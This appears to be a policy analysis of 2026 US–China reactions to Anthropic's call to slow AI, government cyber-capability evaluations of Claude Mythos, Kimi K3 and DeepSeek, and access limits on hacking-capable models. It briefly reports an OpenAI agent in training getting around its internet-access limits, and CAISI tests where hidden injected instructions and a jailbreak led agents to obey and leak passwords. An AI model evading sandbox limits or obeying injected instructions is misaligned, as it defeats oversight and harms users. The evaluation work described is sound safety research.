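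Chinese readers also knew Anthropic's position. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. Two months later, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter with a different emphasis. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter as asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei used the letter's phrase, "pacing the frontier", but his plan started with American companies and their allies. He said, however, that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

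### What Chinese officials said

The clearest official response came from China's foreign ministry on 14 September. Asked about the essay at a press conference, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest, according to WYSO's NPR report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times printed a longer version in which Guo also urged everyone to promote the open and inclusive development of AI. He did not say in either version whether AI should develop more slowly.

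It is less clear what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan, citing the Global Times, reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. NPR instead reports that the ministry was responding to a warning that the FBI and two other American agencies had issued the week before about Chinese companies distilling American models. The ministry called those claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of the AI industry. Both reports may describe the same statement. The ministry handles trade disputes, so it would more naturally respond to the distillation warning, and a newspaper could easily have linked that response to an essay that was in the news that weekend. The remark is therefore weak evidence of how the ministry read the call to slow down.

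Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, warned in an essay published on 13 September that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political and ideological security. He pointed to powerful systems from American companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software weaknesses on a large scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also accused "certain nations", which NPR takes to mean the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

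NPR does not report Chen mentioning Amodei, and Chen's essay appeared only a day after Amodei's, so he may well have written it beforehand. Chen's essay still helps explain why a slowdown might not appeal to him. Although he has some reason to want weaker American models, because he believes they endanger Chinese infrastructure, the danger he described comes mainly from who controls the technology. A slowdown that kept American companies ahead would not change who controls it.

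None of the three, as quoted in these reports, took a position on slowing down itself. Guo objected to the tone and the rivalry, the commerce ministry to accusations and American dominance, and Chen to what foreigners could do with AI. Chinese officials either criticised the terms on which an American executive had offered a slowdown or spoke about something else, so their statements don't show that Beijing rejected one.

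### What Chinese newspapers and researchers said

State newspapers were much more specific. *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, a Reuters report by Laurie Chen, quotes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" disguised as a statement about safety. According to the editorial, Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American hegemony and exclude China from the global governance of AI. The editorial added that excluding China from innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI, a risk its writers evidently took seriously enough to use as an argument.

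The Global Times also ran a news report quoting three Chinese researchers, which People's Daily brought to a wider audience in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If he is right, a Chinese official would have little reason to separate Amodei's opinions from American policy, even though Trump was attacking those opinions at the time.

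China Daily, another state newspaper, said Amodei and his supporters wanted to blunt China's progress, obtain favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. It objected to who would set the terms, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes its comparison of the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But China Daily also wanted the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, and it welcomed their planned AI safety dialogue. Tom's Hardware adds that China's Standardization Administration and Cyberspace Administration have called for monitoring of AI because it may go beyond human control.

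Some Chinese engineers went further than the newspapers. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes the comments on Chinese technology forums as overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism.

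Unlike a spokesperson, Liu has no diplomatic position to defend. But he works for one of Anthropic's competitors, and people who comment under a popular blog post are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers. His post is striking mainly because he was worried about AI himself. He expected it to match him at his job within a year, and he kept working on it because he thought other companies would carry on if he stopped, which was much the same reason that the American companies he distrusted had for continuing.

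### What American officials said

Trump dismissed the calls to slow down on Sunday 13 September, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. As Laurie Chen reports, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he described efforts to make his administration slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. According to The New Indian Express, around the same time he called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

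Other American leaders were milder but gave the same reason. The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports on two of them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the United States would lose its edge to China if it had a moratorium on AI, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but he also wanted the United States to stay ahead. He said elsewhere that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

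American opinion was divided. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, but the most senior American politicians, including the president, said that slowing down would help China. In China, researchers and editorial writers at state newspapers said that Amodei's plan would help the United States, but the foreign ministry's spokesperson did not say who would benefit.

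The accusations also concerned different parts of the essay, so each could be right about its own part. Trump and Johnson were talking about slowing American companies, which by itself would tend to shrink their lead. The Chinese newspapers focused mostly on Amodei's measures on chips and distillation, which would tend to enlarge that lead.

### The claim that both American camps want to contain China

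On 16 September, an article by Qi in the Global Times tried to explain why both sides of the American debate over slowing down should worry China. It quotes Chinese experts, none of whom spoke for the government, as saying the two sides share one aim. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, thought American officials wanted to preserve their country's hegemony by going faster, while AI companies wanted to preserve their lead by getting everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a story that protects investors in companies that had spent heavily without gaining an overwhelming advantage.

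Good evidence supports part of this. NDTV also observes that Trump and Amodei both want to stop China from catching up. But they disagree about how. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and had not yet taken harsher measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia. Amodei wanted tighter rules on both. A Chinese company that needed chips would do better under Trump's policy. A Chinese official who feared that AI would escape control might prefer Amodei's, at least if it came without the chip restrictions.

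Ma and Li also treat wanting to stay ahead as the same as wanting to hold China back. Johnson, in opposing a moratorium, argued that American companies should move faster, which did not require any limit on Chinese ones. The difference may seem small to a Chinese government that wants first place for itself, since only one country can have it, but it matters a great deal to one that mainly wants access to the technology.

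The bigger problem is that the theory can fit any American decision about the pace of AI. If slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, neither can count as restraint. Ma did make one testable prediction, that no company would actually slow down.

### Comparing the readings with the essay

The Global Times editorial was right that Amodei wanted to curb Chinese AI. He said so openly and named the chips, equipment and copying methods he wanted to deny Chinese companies. The editorial was wrong to say that he wanted to exclude China from AI governance. He wrote that a global slowdown would need China, and he proposed several levels of agreement with it. A fairer complaint would be that China's part would come after companies in democracies had settled their own standards. In NPR's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look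 like if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to advanced computing.

The claim that safety was only a disguise is harder to defend. If Amodei had wanted only to hold China back, he could have asked for tighter export controls and left out limits on American companies. In May, Anthropic had argued for staying ahead of China without relying on a slowdown. Outside evaluators and limits on progress would burden Anthropic without weakening China. However, they might burden Anthropic's smaller competitors more, and Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. The plan is consistent with both a sincere fear of AI and a strong wish to stay ahead.

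Trump's reading also only partly fits the essay. Johnson argued against a moratorium, but Amodei had said he did not want to halt training. Amodei had also set a limit meant to prevent what Trump feared. The plan could still help China overtake the United States if officials overestimated the American lead, or if American companies could not speed up again in time.

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. Following includes distillation, reading American research, reusing training materials and adopting methods others have already proven. By this estimate, having a leader to follow roughly halves the gap.

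The analysis considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government limits what American companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates research. These companies would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. Each advance requires several times more computing than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. In the other, companies keep building models but hold them back longer for safety tests. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or even grow. These are estimates about policies nobody has tried, but they count against the assumption that any American slowdown would give China the lead.

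They are less reassuring in Beijing. A delay that preserves or widens the American lead addresses Trump's objection, but for the same reason it confirms part of the Global Times's objection. American companies would also keep their best models private, which is close to what Chen Yixin feared.

Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. Qian argues that American anxiety about China depends less on measured gaps than on other supposed Chinese advantages, many of which matter little to the most advanced AI, so no lead may ever feel large enough. If so, the restrictions on China would take effect first, and the slowdown that was supposed to justify them might never come. Chinese officials could worry about this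 even if they believed Amodei was sincere.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI that powerful. Both questions concern a weakness in the plan. A lead makes the leader safer only if its rival does not respond in a way that uses up the extra time.

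After two months of criticism, Amodei still linked the slowdown to the restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wanted coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also repeated that a complete stop was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

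### Which objections would survive without the restrictions?

If Amodei had proposed the same slowdown without mentioning chips, smuggling or distillation, the most detailed Chinese objections would not have applied. Other objections would still have applied, because they concern almost any slowdown that leading American companies support.

*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that expensive safety rules would protect large companies like Anthropic from smaller ones that could not afford to comply. It also questions the independence of the evaluators Amodei favours. China Daily and Li Yong also suspected a commercial motive. People who agree about little else can share this suspicion because it depends on who is asking for the rules, not on what the rules say about China.

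The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but nobody can measure from outside how fast an AI is improving itself. An agreement on the speed of AI would have this verification problem whether or not American companies sold chips to China.

| Objection | Who raised it | Without the restrictions on China |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and distillation hold Chinese AI back | Global Times, China Daily | It disappears |
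| Americans would write the rules before inviting China | China Daily | It remains until China helps to write them |
| Leading companies want their rivals to slow down | Ma Jihua | It remains |
| Safety rules protect large companies from small ones | The American Conservative | It remains |
| Nobody can check how fast a laboratory is progressing | The New Indian Express | It remains |
| China would overtake the United States | Trump, Johnson | It becomes stronger |

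The first and last rows conflict. Dropping the restrictions would remove China's best evidence that the plan was hostile, but would also let Chinese companies catch up faster during an American slowdown. Keeping them reassures some Americans but confirms what the Global Times said. Amodei chose to reassure Americans, whose government he needed to persuade first.

The New Indian Express argues that Amodei chose the wrong tool. It describes a mathematical model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a follower race. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI and how sure they are that the prize exists. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to the column, the follower in the model stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but cutting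 its chip supply does not have that effect. Yet Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing AI incident data with Beijing.

The argument is a useful corrective, although chip controls could slow a trailing country's push to catch up without ending its desire to try. It also suggests that Trump's words had a downside, because telling the world that whoever wins AI wins everything makes winning seem more valuable.

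### Pauses that asked nothing of China

OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to halt some work after their models' security incidents, and they set no conditions for China. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September statement *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in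 its additional safeguards.

These pauses were narrower than Amodei's plan. Each company stopped only certain kinds of work after a specific failure, and decided for itself when to resume. Neither asked Washington to restrict anyone else, so the Global Times's main objection to Amodei's essay would not apply to them. Trump's objection would apply only weakly, because even if OpenAI had stopped all its work for two weeks, it would have lost about that much of a lead that ChinaTalk estimates at six or seven months.

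The pauses also bear on Ma Jihua's prediction that no company would actually slow down. OpenAI had stopped some of its training a month before he made the prediction, and it stopped more within two weeks after. Ma could reply that a short interruption doesn't count as slowing down, especially when the company then restarts its largest training run. To prove him wrong, a company would have to keep giving up progress when it had no immediate problem to fix.

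The September statements from Beijing and Washington do not show how either government read these pauses. Guo was answering a question about Amodei's essay, and Trump was attacking people who wanted his administration to slow AI down, not companies that paused their own training. A Chinese security official could reasonably see the pauses as some evidence of caution, because the companies had been willing to interrupt valuable work. The official could also reasonably conclude that the companies had admitted their models could break into other organisations' computers, the ability Chen Yixin had warned about.

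## Do capability evaluations reassure a rival or alarm it?

After something went wrong, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models could break into other people's computers. Testers run capability evaluations to learn what a model can do before anything goes wrong. They choose a task that would be harmful in real life, give the model tools to attempt a safe imitation of it, and record how far it gets.

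Testers often remove obstacles to find the most a model can do, since a determined criminal or foreign spy would keep trying to get past them. For example, when British and American government testers compared models in July 2026, they switched off the outer safeguards on the leading American ones. A high score does not mean that an ordinary customer could get the model to do the same thing, or that the model would do it unprompted.

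A rival government that sees a model score high on a test of dangerous capabilities can conclude that the other side is looking for danger and that it has a dangerous model. Both may be true, and the results that matter most for safety are also the most alarming. If a model fails a hacking test, the rival has little reason to worry, but the result also gives the testers little to warn about.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

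The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are puzzles in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could solve the expert-level ones. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

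A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

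UK AISI published its first Mythos results in April. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May, covers a newer version of the same model. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart ran the attack on Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

| Model | Results published | Attacks completed | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
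| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six could be luck. A model that succeeded 45 per cent of the time in the long run would complete three or fewer attempts out of ten about 27 per cent of the time, and six or more about 26 per cent of the time. Better evidence of improvement came from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of systems that control industrial machinery. In April, Mythos got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack machinery. The newer version was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

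These simulated networks have no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI also told Mythos to attack and gave it initial access. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks under those conditions, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A Chinese planner would be wrong to infer from these results that Mythos could shut down a national power grid.

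The planner would also be wrong to treat the April score as a ceiling. AISI expected higher scores with a larger token limit, and the newer version showed that a developer can improve a model considerably without renaming it. A rival can therefore learn from a published score roughly what one version could do when it was tested.

### How governments and experts reacted

British officials treated Mythos as a reason to improve defences. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* reports that the government gave businesses similar advice in an open letter the week after Anthropic's announcement, and that Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned of risks to the whole financial system. Britain is an American ally and its own institute had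 tested the model, so British officials had less reason than Chinese ones to see it as a weapon in unfriendly hands.

The documented reactions in China are to Mythos itself, and only indirectly to its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that Chinese officials privately feared someone could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon. The account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot check how many of the officials' colleagues agreed.

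Public comment was calmer. An April article by Ma Jun in the state-run Global Times, *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案* (roughly, "World nervous about AI finding software flaws, China offers a new solution"), described the technology as a double-edged sword because a model that finds flaws quickly helps the people who repair them but also lowers the skill an attacker needs. Li (2026), who works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, warned in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* that the breakthrough and the growing power of a few technology companies could intensify competition between countries.

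When a reporter asked on 7 May about plans for official talks with the United States on AI, China's foreign ministry replied that it had no information. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* nevertheless suggests that Mythos helped to bring such talks back onto the agenda. The timing fits, although other events could also explain it. If the suggestion is right, alarm made Beijing more willing to talk, whereas in a security dilemma alarm usually leads a rival to build up its own capabilities.

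No Chinese ministry appears to have commented publicly on the British test. It is also impossible to say how much the test added to Chinese fears, because Anthropic had already advertised what Mythos could do. AISI mainly added independent confirmation of some of those capabilities. A Chinese official could dismiss a company's boast more easily than a government laboratory's measurements.

The effect of such measurements on a rival has to be inferred. Fearon attributes war both to private information and to promises that nobody can trust, which suggests that the measurements would help with only the first problem. A published score makes it harder to bluff about what a model can do, and so shortens the period of mutual uncertainty that Kreps fears, but it doesn't guarantee how the model's owner will behave. Publication is some evidence of good faith, because a government planning a surprise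 attack would probably run the same test and keep the result secret. The evidence is weak, though, because a government that wanted to intimidate its rivals would publish too.

### When Washington tests Chinese models

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it released a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard tests). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

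Some of CAISI's tests plainly concern safety. In one, testers hid malicious instructions in material that the models handled while acting as agents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on American models, and some of the DeepSeek agents sent out users' passwords in the simulation. The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

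But CAISI also compared prices, counted downloads and measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. A company choosing a supplier might want to know all this, but a low price and popularity don't make a model dangerous. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the exercise as a contest. He called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates".

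The testers were more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quotes their disclaimer that the study did not assert any model's "superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations. Lutnick's version spread more widely. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies compared the Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", a reference to the telecommunications company that Washington regards as a security threat. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post ran *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) under the label "Tech war" and gave prominence to the words "adversary AI".

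These readers' interpretation was fair, because Donald Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition in AI. The government received the ranking it had asked for, which also contained some useful safety research.

CAISI's later reports have less of Lutnick's tone. It found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In May 2026 CAISI gave that title to DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. It reached this figure by a method that education researchers use to mark exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

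p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

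Going by DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was only about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the answers to those. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate, but they are less likely to persuade DeepSeek, which cannot check questions it has not seen.

CAISI also published results that favoured the Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the previous year's finding. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that no publicly known attack had managed to hijack the Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to write attack code when the purpose was not obviously malicious, and it answered sensitive biological questions more readily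 than American models did. This mixed report is the best evidence that CAISI's evaluations are also safety work, because propagandists would have had little reason to publish it.

### One gap, two uses

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, makes a similar comparison but describes it as one between open and closed models, although both open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese. It found that they matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's separate tests put GLM-5.2 level with a model Anthropic had released four months earlier, which agrees with the lower end of the newer range.

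AISI measured the gap between closed and open models for defensive reasons. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or stop people from removing the safeguards. The gap is therefore the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download capabilities that only a few companies now control. AISI also acknowledged the benefits of open models, including for its own research.

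AISI cannot publish a figure that only defenders will use. A hospital can use a four-month gap to repair its network, but under Amodei's plan the same gap limits any delay by Anthropic to four months. People who want tighter chip controls can also cite the shrinking gap. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the British figures as a race, although it also mentioned the safety problem.

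The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well behind the strongest American models, which reached step 28.5 of the network attack on average. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, those models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers judged that it could attack small and weakly defended networks, as AISI had said of Mythos, and repeated the warnings about the simulation. Using one standard for both countries' models makes the exercise look more like safety work.

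The timing of the assessment made it look more like a contest. It came out on 23 July, a day after Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model. Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*, quotes the reply to Kratsios from Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, who credited China's AI progress to "self-reliance" and opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology. Gokce does not report Lin mentioning the assessment.

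The Chinese commerce ministry was also talking about distillation when it accused Washington of seeking technological hegemony. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) dates that statement to 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. The ministry added that it was willing to discuss AI between governments on equal terms. In both statements Beijing disputed claims about how Chinese companies had built their models, but it did not dispute the test results or object to testing.

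China's government supports evaluation at home. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that an October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to improving the evaluation of AI risks. If Beijing later objects to the American and British tests, it will find it easier to complain about who chooses and runs them than about testing itself.

### Sharing the tests themselves

Governments could make their evaluations less suspicious by showing each other how the tests work. A rival that could run the same test would not have to take the score on trust. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that this is risky because a test of hacking ability can also help train a model to hack. The Last Ones, one such test, automatically records how far each attempt gets. A developer with a copy could run a model through it thousands of times,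 each time adjusting the model to behave more as it did in its most successful attempts.

RAND cites a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology. The United States shared permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, with the Soviet Union. It refused to share them with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would then feel safe keeping its weapons closer to readiness. RAND worries that making AI safer could similarly encourage China to use it in more military systems. This argument is uncomfortable because it implies that a country can have an interest in its rival's AI being less reliable, though RAND accepts that the United States also has an interest in preventing accidents with Chinese AI.

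It therefore recommends that the two countries avoid technical matters and discuss how to manage risks, report accidents, define unacceptable abilities and run a safety institute. RAND thinks the United States could learn from China too, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force at the time required some form of incident reporting.

Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* goes further and proposes modest joint work to rebuild trust. Its proposals include technical exchanges on safety evaluation, which are close to what RAND wants to avoid, and scenario exercises, held jointly or in parallel, on AI failures that one side might mistake for an attack. Suppose a port's computers fail and nobody knows whether an AI system malfunctioned or a foreign government attacked. Officials in Beijing and Washington could each work out whom they would suspect and whom they would call, then compare answers without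 having to reveal anything about their models.

Such exercises would test officials rather than AI. To learn about each other's models, the two governments would also have to run an agreed test on their own systems and exchange the scores. Each could still cheat by testing a weaker model.

| What a government shares | What its rival could learn | What its rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that it tests for hacking ability | Very little, since anyone can say this | Almost nothing |
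| General advice on how to test | Whether its testers are competent | Better tests of its own models |
| Scores | Roughly how capable the models are | A warning, and a target to beat |
| Tasks and marking software | Whether the scores are believable | Material for training a better hacker |

The table is an inference from RAND's argument, and nobody has measured the downsides. Governments already share general advice. NIST notes that an international network for AI measurement has published a list of good testing practices, and a US–China plan of November 2026 to exchange testing practices would belong in the same row. The bottom row matters less when the material is already public. For example, Carnegie Mellon University has published the browser test on which Kimi K3 did badly, so anyone can use it.

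RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American methods eventually, but thinks that even a few months' delay could matter if progress speeds up. Secrecy also keeps a test accurate, as CAISI's dispute with DeepSeek shows, because a developer can train a model on any questions it has seen. A rival therefore has the most trouble checking the tests that give the most reliable results.

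A tester that both governments trusted could keep the test questions secret from both. But the governments disagree about who that tester could be. According to AI Safety in China, Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Kratsios has told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies.

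## Are guardrails and access limits read as caution or as exclusion?

In June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards blocked most requests to do with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited access to a small number of trusted partners. Someone who gets a refusal from Fable can assume that everyone else using it would get the same one, while someone without access to Mythos knows that others have it.

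Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check each conversation and stop Fable from answering if a request looks harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably innocent. This wider safety margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, but a programmer fixing her own code gets more refusals.

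Fable's classifiers screen people by what they ask, whereas access limits depend on something else about them, such as their employer or citizenship. Any limit of this kind will exclude some harmless people and admit some dangerous ones. The people in this table are invented examples.

| Basis of the limit | Case | Harmless people it can shut out | Dangerous people it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
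| The request | Fable 5's classifiers | A programmer checking her own code | An attacker who has found a way round the classifiers |
| An invitation | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A bank that nobody invited | A dishonest employee of an invited company |
| Nationality | The American order of June 2026 | A British hospital's security team | An American criminal |
| Ownership | Anthropic's ban of September 2025 | A Chinese-owned hotel chain in Singapore | A front company with no visible Chinese owner |

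An access limit is easy to defend as caution when it closely matches the danger. As it shuts out more people who pose no danger, those people have more reason to suspect that it serves another purpose.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It therefore withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on the programme, Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers.

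Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Some outsiders accepted the defensive reasoning at once. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) endorsed the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Early results supported his view. Anthropic reported in May that the makers of the Firefox web browser, using Mythos, had fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The restricted release therefore protected many people who had no access to Mythos, since Firefox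 users in Beijing benefit from those fixes as much as users in Boston.

It did not protect them all equally, because a German bank or a Chinese electricity company also runs software written only for itself, which Apple and Microsoft have no reason to check. Such an organisation would need Mythos, or someone willing to use it on its behalf, to get the same head start. It also has to trust that nobody with access will use the model to look for its weaknesses.

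Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, as saying that the world had to prevent misuse, but that all relevant institutions should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model "to avoid competitive distortions". Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the agency's head, Claudia Plattner, thought the question of who could get such tools had profound implications for national and European sovereignty.

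The European Commission, the EU's executive, also asked for access. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it had tried for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI was meanwhile offering the Commission its own hacking model, which made Anthropic's refusal look more like a choice than a necessity. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access if needed once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August.

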